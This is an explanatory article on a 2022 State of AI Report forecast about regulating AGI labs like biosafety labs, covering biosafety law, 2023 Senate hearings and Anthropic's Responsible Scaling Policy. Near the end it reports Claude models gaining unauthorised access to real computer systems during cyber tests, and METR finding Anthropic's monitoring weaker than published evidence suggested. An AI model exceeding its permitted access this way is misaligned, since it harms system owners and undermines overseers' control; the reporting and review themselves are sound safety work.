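# The State of AI Report's 2022 forecast that a politician would back regulating AGI labs like biosafety labs

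## What did the report predict, and how are biosafety labs regulated?

The State of AI Report is an annual slide deck on research, industry, politics and safety in artificial intelligence. Two investors, Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, started it in 2018, and each edition ends with predictions for the next twelve months. They predicted in the 11 October 2022 edition that an elected politician would back a proposal to regulate AGI labs like biosafety labs. An AGI lab is a company or institute that aims to build artificial general intelligence, machines that match or exceed people across economically valuable tasks. Staff in a biosafety lab handle microbes under precautions that get stricter as the microbes get more dangerous.

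Benaich is a biologist by training, with a Cambridge doctorate in cancer research, and runs the venture capital firm Air Street Capital. Hogarth co-founded the concert service Songkick and later the investment firm Plural. Benaich told Zeta Alpha, in an interview titled *Nathan Benaich*, that he and Hogarth wanted the report to be credible both to a researcher at OpenAI or DeepMind and to a politician. He said they include predictions partly to "keep the report spicy" and partly to make themselves work out where things might go.

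State of AI Report grades each prediction a year later as a hit, a partial or a miss, with a one-line reason. A partial is a prediction that got the general direction right but failed a specific condition, for example because a different actor drove the trend. Because the authors grade their own predictions, State of AI Report (2026) advises readers to treat partials with suspicion. The forecasts made from 2018 to 2025 produced 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The 2022 list did slightly better than average, with five hits, one partial and three misses. The biosafety forecast was one of those misses. It is still the only miss in the policy category on the scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026).

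### The forecast and the case for it

The seventh of nine forecasts in *State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2022) is that a "proposal to regulate AGI Labs like Biosafety Labs gets backing from an elected UK ..." (slide 108).

The report offers little direct support for the forecast. Its safety section, slides 94 to 106, opens with warnings from Alan Turing, I.J. Good and Marvin Minsky about machines that escape human control. It then quotes the UK's 2021 national AI strategy, which said the government took the long-term risk of "non-aligned AGI" seriously. It also cites a survey in which 69% of machine-learning researchers wanted AI safety to have more priority, an estimate that 300 people worked on safety full time, and figures showing that much more money went into making systems more capable than into safety. Most of the remaining slides describe technical research. The nearest thing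 to laboratory containment is a line about Conjecture, a London start-up that had published its internal policy on handling hazardous information.

No slide sets out a biosafety proposal, and the word "biosafety" appears nowhere else in the deck's text. Two slides outside the safety section cover related subjects. On slide 46, Hogarth and Benaich describe researchers who steered a drug-discovery model towards the nerve agent VX, which shows why somemight think of AI work as hazardous in itself. On slide 92, they summarise the EU's draft AI Act as a law about systems that companies put on the market or into use, whereas biosafety rules apply much earlier, during research.

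Benaich explained the reasoning to Zeta Alpha about two months after publication. He said that people who experiment with viruses have to supply protocols and safety measures, work in a specific facility and log what they do, while people who work on a computer do not have to do any of this. He thought it "not unlikely" that some politicians would object to the difference. But he thought rules would probably have to apply to a particular kind of work, and he did not know where to draw the line. He called regulating a whole organisation because one part of it does risky work "quite a blunt instrument".

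Hogarth went much further in an April 2023 essay for the Financial Times, which Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) summarised and Today in the Markets' *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* reproduced in full. He used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself. He wanted two regimes, both taken from biology. Regulators could treat narrowly useful AI like new drugs, with trials before approval, and God-like AI like gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily.

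He then offered a thought experiment called the Island, in which experts trying to build God-like AI would do so only inside a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. Any attempt elsewhere would be illegal, and a system could leave the facility for commercial use only after its makers had proved it safe. Hogarth cited Cern, the intergovernmental particle physics laboratory, as a precedent for taking the profit motive out of risky research. He also urged legislators to question AI leaders under oath, and governments to control access to the most advanced chips before the end of 2023.

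The Island is stricter than anything in biosafety. Universities, public agencies and private institutes run laboratories at the highest biosafety level in several countries, and no government has confined the work to one site. Hogarth also overstated the precedent when he wrote that gain-of-function research is under strict international regulation. No treaty requires such research to be licensed. The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons, and the World Health Organization's laboratory manual is only advisory. The best-known moratorium, in the United States from October 2014 to December 2017, paused federal funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The government could only ask privately funded scientists to join the pause.

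Two months after the essay, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced that Hogarth would chair a new body with an initial £100 million for AI safety research. Ministers later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. He had been a small shareholder in the AGI lab Anthropic, and Tech Monitor reported that he would divest his AI interests. The post gave him influence, but he was appointed to it, so his own support for the idea could not have fulfilled a forecast about elected politicians. He also left the report. According to Data Phoenix's *The State of the State of AI report compiles half a decade* (2023), Benaich and Air Street Capital produced the 2023 edition, which graded the forecast, without him.

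### How biosafety regulation works

Biosafety means managing accidents with dangerous organisms, and biosecurity means preventing theft and deliberate misuse. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, makes this distinction and adds that many measures serve both purposes. The distinction matters for the forecast because the toughest American laboratory rules grew out of fear of terrorism more than fear of accidents.

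The four biosafety levels (BSLs) come from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a manual by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its sixth edition dates from 2020. BSL-1 is for organisms that do not normally make healthy adults ill, such as harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli*. Researchers work at an open bench, wash their hands and keep food out of the room. BSL-2 is for moderate hazards such as *Salmonella*. Staff are trained to handle pathogens, the laboratory restricts entry during work, and researchers do anything likely to create a fine spray inside a biological safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure with filters.

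BSL-3 is for organisms that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. Staff handle all infectious material in cabinets or similar enclosures and enter through two sets of self-closing doors, and the ventilation draws air from clean areas towards contaminated ones. At BSL-4, the level for Ebola and similar viruses, staff either wear full-body suits with their own air supply or reach into a sealed cabinet through built-in gloves. People in suits leave through a chemical shower. The laboratory filters its exhaust air and decontaminates all its waste.

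A biosafety level depends on both the microbe and the work being done with it. A risk assessment starts with the microbe's risk group, which is on a separate scale from 1 to 4, and then accounts for the procedure. Growing a large volume of a bacterium can raise the level, and handling a killed sample can lower it. In the United States, the scientist in charge proposes a level and the institution's own safety staff review it; no regulator assigns it. For genetic engineering, an institutional biosafety committee with at least two members from outside the institution also reviews the level.

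A lab's legal obligations depend on who funds it and which organisms it keeps. The manual is guidance. The NIH has separate guidelines for genetic engineering, which bind any institution that takes NIH money for such work, and the penalty for ignoring them is losing that money. A private company that takes no federal funds and keeps no specially listed organisms is subject mainly to general workplace-safety law and, in some places, to state or city rules. AGI labs are private companies, mostly with private money, so they could largely ignore a faithful copy of the American biosafety levels.

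The Federal Select Agent Program, run by the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, regulates several dozen listed organisms and toxins. Congress passed the law behind it in 2002, after the anthrax letters of the previous autumn. Anyone in the United States who wants to possess, use or transfer a listed organism or toxin must register first, regardless of who funds the work, and possession without registration is a crime. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture review the list at least every two years. The revision that took effect in January 2025 removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and people.

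The larger change of 2025 came on 5 May, when President Donald Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new oversight policy was ready. The order also called for a strategy to oversee research without federal funding, a gap in regulation that would include private AI companies. In August 2026 GovAI proposed a central registry of accidents and near misses in AI-assisted biology, building on select-agent reporting. The registry would cover biologists who use AI but not the training of AI models.

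In Britain and the EU, the levels themselves are legally binding. Under the UK's Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002, an official list puts each organism in one of four hazard groups, which determines the minimum containment required. Employers must notify the Health and Safety Executive at least 20 working days before first using an organism from the three highest groups. A 2001 anti-terrorism law also lets the police ask who has access to the most dangerous organisms. The EU's directive on biological agents, adopted in 2000, also has four risk groups and compulsory containment measures, and it requires employers to give national authorities 30 days' notice.

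### One virus through the system

Suppose a US university wants to test a drug on live Ebola virus. Ebola is in risk group 4, and growing the live virus calls for a BSL-4 laboratory, which very few universities have. If the university has one, it applies to register with the Select Agent Program. The application lists the organism, the rooms, the planned work, the people who will have access and a "responsible official" who answers for compliance. It also includes plans for biosafety, security and emergencies. The biosafety plan must be good enough to contain the virus, and because inspectors judge it largely against the CDC and NIH manual, the manual's advice becomes an obligation.

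The FBI checks each person on the list against criminal, immigration and other records, and the approval lasts at most three years. Because Ebola is in the program's top tier, the employer must also assess each worker's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it afterwards. The university can obtain the virus only once its registration is in place, and the government must authorise each shipment in advance.

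Once work begins, the laboratory keeps an inventory of its stocks and a record of who enters. If a researcher tears a glove and may have been exposed, or if a vial goes missing, the university must tell the government immediately and send a written report within seven days. Inspectors can arrive without notice. The registration, like the FBI approvals, lasts three years at most. If scientists kill the virus by a method that they have shown to work, the remains no longer count as a select agent and can go to an ordinary laboratory.

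### Five features, and what they would mean for AI

The Ebola case includes all five features of the biosafety model. In the United States, the grading comes from the guidance, while the other four are legal duties for anyone holding a select agent. The table gives the equivalent of each feature for a company training a frontier model, which is one of the most capable models of its time.

| Feature | In a biosafety lab | For a company training a frontier model |
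|---|---|---|
| Graded levels | Precautions rise in four steps with the danger of the organism and the procedure | Rules sort models or training runs by danger and add duties at each step |
| Containment during the work | Cabinets, airflow and suits apply from the first experiment | Isolated computers, limits on internal use and tight security for the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) apply before any release |
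| Prior authorisation of the facility | The lab registers before the organism arrives | The company needs official permission for the site or the training run before it starts |
| Vetting of staff | The FBI checks everyone with access | An outside authority clears everyone who can reach the weights or alter the training |
| Inspection with incident reporting | Inspectors visit unannounced, and the lab must report exposures, losses and releases | Inspectors see internal systems, and the company must report stolen weights or a model that gets out of its test environment |

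The first feature is the hardest to apply to AI. A virologist knows that a vial holds Ebola before opening it and can choose the biosafety level accordingly, but a company starting a training run does not know exactly what the model will be able to do. Hogarth and Benaich noted on a 2022 slide that some abilities appear unpredictably once models reach a critical size, which makes safety harder to evaluate. A regulator would therefore have to grade the run in advance by a proxy, such as the amount of computing power, and again after tests had shown what the model could do.

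A better answer to Benaich's worry about bluntness is that select-agent registration covers named rooms, organisms and people, not a whole university. A similar AI rule would apply to particular training runs and the staff and machines involved in them, though someone would still have to decide which runs count.

### What would have counted?

The State of AI Report favours forecasts with a named event, a threshold and a deadline. For example, one forecast on the 2022 list required generative audio tools to attract 100,000 developers by September 2023, and another required more than $100 million for alignment organisations. Number 7 specifies only a deadline and a class of people, so the reader has to guess the other criteria.

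"Proposal" could mean a bill, a think tank's paper or a paragraph in a newspaper, in which case Hogarth's Island would count. "Backing" could mean sponsoring legislation, voting for it or praising it in an interview. The word "like" is the hardest to interpret. A licensing regime, which requires companies to get official permission before doing certain work, has one of the five features, but so do the rules for pharmacies and nuclear power stations, which nobody would call biosafety regulation. It is also unclear whether the politician had to mention biology, or whether a plan with the right features would qualify under another name.

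On the loosest reading, the forecast would have come true if a single backbench MP had praised Hogarth's essay. The strictest reading required an elected politician to sponsor, within a year, a detailed scheme with graded levels, containment and inspectors, at a time when no government licensed anyone to train a model.

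## Did any elected politician back the idea within the year, and was "No" the right grade?

Political interest in AI grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, seven weeks into the forecast window. Before the window closed on 12 October 2023, politicians in Washington and London had called for licences for AI companies, and the European Parliament had voted for rules on the largest models. When these politicians compared AI with something already regulated, it was mostly with nuclear power, medicines or cars.

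### The Senate hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023, a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry. Altman asked the senators to regulate his own business, suggesting that the government license both the development and the release of models above some capability threshold (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). A new agency would issue the licences and could withdraw them. Companies would have to test for dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself out of their control, and independent experts would audit the results.

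Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman where the law should draw the line. Altman answered that computing power would be the easiest measure but that he would prefer to use a model's abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. His plan was closer to biosafety regulation than most of what followed, because it applied to building a model as well as selling one. But the precedent he cited was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons.

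Marcus preferred the US Food and Drug Administration as a model, which reviews medicines before companies can sell them. He wanted a similar review before anyone released an AI system to a hundred million people. He also suggested an international body for AI safety research based on Cern, which Hogarth had used as a precedent a month earlier. Montgomery opposed a new agency and thought Congress should regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

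Two senators compared AI with nuclear power. Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear plant without a licence from a commission. He wanted an agency that could grant AI licences and take them away. Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, said much the same and added that someone independent should test the system. Altman called the nuclear comparison "a great analogy".

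Graham and Welch could have borrowed much more than the licence from nuclear regulation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every working power plant, operators must report accidents, and anyone who enters sensitive areas unescorted must pass a background check. These rules have a lot in common with the biosafety model, but neither senator mentioned them.

Other senators were less sure. Mazie Hirono said she could not yet picture a licensing scheme for something so vast, though she agreed that AGI would need one. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, said companies usually end up controlling the agencies meant to watch them. He asked why Congress should not simply let people sue. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, warned that AI companies would "run circles around" any agency without enough money and scientific expertise.

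Blumenthal also made the remark closest to biosafety. Looking for precedents besides nuclear weapons, he named "the genome project, the research on genetics where there was international cooperation". Much of modern biosafety regulation began in genetics. In 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions for splicing DNA from one organism into another, and the NIH guidelines that followed in 1976 set out four levels of physical containment. Blumenthal didn't mention this history, and went on to ask Altman about independent testing and "nutrition labels" for AI models, which are ideas from consumer protection.

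### Britain and the European Parliament in June

About three weeks later, Lucy Powell, a Labour MP who was then the party's spokesperson on digital policy, told the Guardian that developers in Britain should need a licence to build advanced AI models. She gave medicines and nuclear power as examples of industries that the government already regulates through bodies at arm's length from ministers. As an MP who wanted controls on how companies build models as well as on how people use them, Powell is one of the better candidates for fulfilling the forecast, but she did not propose biosafety levels or anything like them.

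The largest group of elected politicians to support AI regulation during the window was the 499 members of the European Parliament who voted on 14 June for its version of the EU's AI Act, with 28 against and 93 abstaining. Parliament had added duties for companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. These companies would have to assess and reduce risks, and register each model in an EU database, before putting it on the market. But Parliament also largely exempted research, testing and development before that point, which is the stage that biosafety rules cover.

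### The Senate hearing of July 2023

On 21 July President Joe Biden announced voluntary commitments by seven AI companies. One commitment was to protect unreleased model weights with cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders, which is a form of containment. Biden was an elected politician too, but no regulator could enforce the commitments. Blumenthal called them "unspecific and unenforceable" when his subcommittee met again four days later.

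Blumenthal opened that meeting with a list of standards he thought were gaining support in both parties. The first, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), was "a licensing regime for companies that are engaged in high-risk AI development". He also wanted audits by outsiders or a new agency, legal limits on some uses of AI in elections and nuclear warfare, and more disclosure. Later he noted that aviation has a system for reporting accidents, but an AI company that discovers an alarming failure has nowhere to report it and no duty to do so. He asked the witnesses whether they would support such a duty, and they agreed.

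The witnesses were Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Amodei compared AI models to cars and aeroplanes, which are useful but can kill people if designed badly. In his opening statement he asked for safety tests before release. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) also asked for tests at regular checkpoints during training, so that developers could deal with a dangerous ability before continuing. He also wanted strict cybersecurity rules for stored models. Eight weeks later, Anthropic published a safety policy modelled on the biosafety levels, but Amodei had not mentioned the levels in his spoken or written testimony.

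Russell recalled that designers of nuclear plants once had to show that they could expect no more than one major core accident every 10,000 years, and that the standard had since risen to one in 10 million years. He attributed that progress to understanding the materials and designs, and thought AI researchers were only beginning to understand their own systems. He supported licensing and a national agency, and wanted the government to force companies to withdraw any system that broke certain rules.

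Bengio's plan came closest to the biosafety model. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he proposed licences for companies and for individuals with access to highly capable systems. He compared such access to flying a passenger jet or holding a security clearance, both restricted to people with the right skills and character. Developers would have to document their safety analysis before training began, register models that used more than a set amount of computing power, and submit to independent audits. Riskier systems would get more scrutiny, and the government would limit what the most capable ones could do on the internet.

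Bengio also wanted "highly secure" laboratories overseen by several countries. These sound like BSL-4 facilities, but his proposal was quite different from Hogarth's Island. The laboratories were for research on defences against dangerous AI, not for all advanced AI development. He preferred a network of independent laboratories to one central site, so that the work could continue if one of the governments involved stopped being democratic.

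Near the end of the hearing, Bengio said that universities needed ethics review boards for AI "just like we have for biology and medicine". He worried that academics might publish code that someone with more money could turn into something dangerous. This was the most direct comparison with the oversight of biological research at either hearing, and the boards he proposed resemble the institutional biosafety committees that review genetic engineering. None of the senators pursued the comparison. In his written testimony, Bengio had used a different benchmark, asking for more scrutiny than governments apply to medicines, transport or nuclear power.

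No senator suggested that AI companies should work under the same rules as laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. This is a little surprising, because the participants talked about biology for much of the afternoon, though almost entirely as something that AI might make more dangerous. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might be able to supply the missing steps for a biological attack, and Blumenthal spoke of "pandemic-grade viruses".

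### The September framework

On 8 September 2023, five weeks before the forecast window closed, Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page outline for an AI law. Under their proposal, an independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to manage its risks, test models before deployment, control the quality of its data and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants.

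Hawley's support was notable because he had been so sceptical of agencies in May. The framework addressed his objection with rules against conflicts of interest for the regulator's staff, and it kept his idea of letting people sue. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* lists Microsoft's vice chair Brad Smith among the witnesses at a hearing on 12 September, where he supported licences for advanced models. But the framework was not a bill, and the bill that Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced that summer dealt with AI companies' liability and did not include licences.

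The table shows how well the strongest candidates match the five features of the biosafety model. It includes Bengio for comparison, though as a professor he could not have fulfilled the forecast.

| Feature | Graham and Welch, May | Powell, June | Blumenthal and Hawley, September | Bengio, July (not elected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded levels | Not specified | Not specified | One threshold, no levels | More scrutiny for greater risks, but no defined levels |
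| Containment during the work | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Partly, through limits on access and on what models can do online |
| Prior authorisation | Licence to build | Licence to build | Licence for advanced or high-risk models | Licence for companies |
| Vetting of staff | Not specified | Not specified | Only conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's own staff | Licence for people with access |
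| Inspection with incident reporting | Independent testing (Welch) | Not specified | Audits and incident reports | Audits and incident reports |

Among elected politicians, Blumenthal and Hawley came closest to fulfilling the forecast. They proposed two of the five features and a rough version of a third, but left out containment, which is the main purpose of a biosafety lab. They proposed testing models before deployment, but a licensed company could still have trained and studied a dangerous model on ordinary computers connected to the internet.

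### Miss or partial?

The State of AI Report graded the forecast "No" in October 2023 because calls for regulation had grown but there was "no backing for the BSL approach yet". That is a broad claim, and the scorecard does not list any speeches or debates that the graders checked. Congress, the House of Commons and the European Parliament had almost 1,900 members in total, and on the loosest reading of the forecast, one friendly remark from any of them would have been enough for a "Yes". The two Senate hearings support the grade, since several senators there were looking for a precedent and none of them chose biosafety, but the hearings cannot prove that no politician anywhere did.

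A partial grade would have been reasonable under the rules that State of AI Report now publishes, because the forecast got the general direction right. Elected politicians supported much stricter regulation of AGI labs, and some wanted it to begin before release. Anthropic's policy also fits the rules' example of "the right trend through the wrong actor", because a company adopted the biosafety idea within the forecast window, whereas the forecast was about a politician.

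The graders have also been more generous to other forecasts. The second forecast on the 2022 list, that the chipmaker NVIDIA would announce a strategic relationship with an AGI-focused organisation, got a partial grade because NVIDIA had invested in several such organisations instead of one. A 2023 forecast, that a generative AI company would face an investigation over misuse in the 2024 US election, got a partial grade with the explanation "Not yet, but there's still time." By that standard, the biosafety forecast seems to deserve a partial grade too.

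But the graders have sometimes been stricter. In 2025 they predicted that "AI neutrality" would emerge as a foreign policy doctrine, and they graded it a miss because people had discussed neutral AI hubs but no government had adopted the doctrine. They also graded as a miss a forecast about Apple's research on AI that runs on phones, even though they describe it as "the right trend and the wrong protagonist", which is almost exactly their definition of a partial. Because these precedents are inconsistent, the grade has to depend on what the forecast predicted.

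On that basis, a miss is the better grade. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so it would have been easy to predict in October 2022 that some politician would support regulating AI. The comparison with biosafety labs made the forecast specific, and that part failed. If Hogarth and Benaich had instead predicted that a politician would back licensing AGI labs, Graham would have proved them right in May 2023. The NVIDIA case is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because NVIDIA did form relationships with AGI-focused companies, and the graders objected only that there were too many of them. Anthropic's policy doesn't make the forecast correct either, since a company's rules for itself are not regulation.

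Changing the biosafety forecast's grade from "No" to partial would make little difference to the report's record. The 2022 list scored 5.5 out of 9, or 61%, with half credit for its one partial. The change would raise that to 6 out of 9, or 67%, and would raise the score for all 69 graded forecasts from 57% to 58%. The share of full hits would stay the same for both the 2022 list and the full set.

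The effect is larger among the policy forecasts, which have produced three hits, three partials and this one miss. Regrading the miss as a partial would raise their score from 64% to 71% and leave the category with no misses. That record would depend partly on how the scorecard categorizes forecasts. Hogarth and Benaich also wrongly predicted in 2018 that a government would block the takeover of a leading machine-learning company, but the scorecard lists that miss under geopolitics.

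Later events cannot change the grade. In 2018 the two investors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They graded it a miss in 2019. By 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. That year's report revisited some of the older misses, but the scorecard still shows the original grades.

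## How did AI companies borrow the biosafety levels?

On 19 September 2023, about three weeks before the forecast window closed, Anthropic adopted voluntary safety rules with graded levels. Anthropic (2023) called the rules the Responsible Scaling Policy ("scaling" is the industry's word for making models more capable) and said it had modelled the levels "loosely" on the US biosafety levels. The company has since rewritten the policy several times, and little of the original system of levels remains.

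### The 2023 policy

Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, paired a set of dangerous abilities with the precautions that Anthropic promised to take. ASL-1 covered systems that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, that a model directly caused and would not have happened without it. ASL-2 covered Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time. A model at this level might give information about biological weapons that a search engine wouldn't find, but too unreliably to be much use.

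A model could reach ASL-3 by substantially increasing the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or by showing early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic listed five sample tasks for the second test, including writing a program that spreads across a network of badly protected computers. Each would take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and passing half the tasks triggered ASL-3.

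Some ASL-3 precautions applied as soon as the model existed. Anthropic promised to make the model's weights hard for criminals to steal and expensive even for governments, and to share its training methods only with staff who needed them. Other precautions had to be in place before anyone, including Anthropic's own researchers, used the model. The model would pass only if experts failed to get serious help from it after dozens of hours on each dangerous subject. Anthropic would also use automated systems to look for misuse and keep records of use for at least 30 days.

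Anthropic acknowledged the comparison's main weakness, which is that the highest biosafety levels are for pathogens that already exist, whereas ASL-4 would be for systems nobody had built. The company therefore left ASL-4 undefined. To catch a model before it reached ASL-3, Anthropic promised to test models during training each time their "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods) had grown fourfold.

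Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning when a model would still need about six times more effective compute to become dangerous. If a model reaches the warning point just after one test, its effective compute grows at most fourfold before the next, which still leaves it short of the danger point by a factor of 1.5. Anthropic promised to stop training if the ASL-3 security measures were not ready by then. This promise was much closer to biosafety than anything the senators proposed in 2023, because it restricted the research itself.

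### Claude Opus 4 and the first use of ASL-3

Anthropic first activated the ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. By then it had replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to show that a model was well short of each dangerous ability. The relevant ability was significantly helping someone with a basic scientific education make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, although it had not concluded that it did. Biologists similarly take extra precautions with a sample they have not identified.

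Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had a version of Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, raised the score to 42%, and Anthropic kept it at ASL-2. The trial was small, its margins of error were wide, and it measured only written plans, which fall far short of a working weapon.

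The most important new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers as they appear and block help with weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and exempted some vetted users with legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous biology. To protect the weights, it required two people to approve access and limited how fast data could leave the systems that stored them. A large model's weights are a very big file, so with this limit a thief would need a long time to copy them, giving security staff more chance to notice.

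Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or employees working under pressure from a government. The company argued that weapons misuse was more likely to come from the many users who might get around the safeguards than from the few employees able to steal a model. American biosafety rules are much stricter about insiders and require FBI checks. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

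The protections also had an eleven-month gap in their classifiers, which Anthropic missed for a long time and disclosed in August 2026, according to a cybersecurity blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### What remains of the levels

Anthropic dismantled its system of levels in stages. In October 2024 it stopped applying the levels to models and used them only for groups of safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define each level before building models at the level below, because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be alarming in biology but harmless in other ways, and a single number would not show the difference.

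The biggest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026. For more capable models, Anthropic abandoned fixed lists of controls as "overly rigid". Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), updated to version 3.4 in July, instead describes four dangerous abilities and, for each, the safety argument a developer should be able to make. The policy still uses ASL names for protections already in place, and Anthropic promises to keep the ASL-3 protections or better ones.

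Anthropic also gave up its unconditional promise to stop training. It reasoned that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It now commits to delaying its most capable models when it has a clear lead, or when all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It says it may pause in other circumstances, but does not have to. Many of its former obligations are now recommendations for the whole industry.

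Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met one of its new thresholds, which concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on what it expected from future models. In 2023 it had suggested that a similar ability might define ASL-4, with outside audits and security strong enough to resist governments. Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold makes some outside reviews compulsory but does not by itself stop training.

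Later that month, the company did pause the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But its chief executive, Amodei (2026), presented both steps as voluntary in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Two competitors have similar policies without the biological labels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known threat, and Critical if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development if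 the model is Critical.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. The levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, and the company recommends how tightly to secure a model's weights at each one. Neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI presents its thresholds as a version of the biosafety levels. OpenAI mentions a CDC category of dangerous pathogens, but only to illustrate what a model might help someone make.

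### Anthropic's policy and the five features

The table compares Anthropic's first policy and version 3.4 with the biosafety model.

| Feature | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Graded levels | Three defined levels and a promise to define more | ASL names for existing protections; separate thresholds for future abilities |
| Containment during the work | Security in place before training continues, or training stops | Security and internal monitoring; a duty to delay only in some competitive situations |
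| Prior authorisation | None from outside the company | None from outside the company |
| Vetting of staff | The company's own programme against insider threats | The company's own monitoring of insiders |
| Inspection with incident reporting | Outside audits suggested for ASL-4; incidents shared with other labs | Outside review in some cases; a yearly check of procedures |

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether the company has assessed a risk properly and can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' models being dangerous anyway. The trust is a group with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors. American laboratories also choose their own biosafety levels, but Anthropic's policy has no equivalent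 of the government registration that a laboratory needs to handle Ebola.

An outside review is required if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public risk report omits information an outside researcher would need. The trust can also request one. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them.

Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously. Anthropic must investigate and must tell the board about any confirmed breach that creates a serious safety risk, but it can choose whether to tell the public. The policy sets no penalty, though some laws now require companies to publish such frameworks.

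Anthropic had something like a laboratory leak in 2026. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. It had deliberately run the models without their usual cyber safeguards, and a mistake in an outside firm's test environment had let them reach the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to both poor operational security and the models' willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

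### What METR could check

METR began as ARC Evals, which advised Anthropic on the 2023 policy. In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it but did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions.

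Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do more damage, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had admitted some of this uncertainty in its *Risk Report* (2026), which lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

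The most worrying finding concerned Anthropic's monitoring, which METR thought was weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR based this view on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, so only someone with the internal version could have known.

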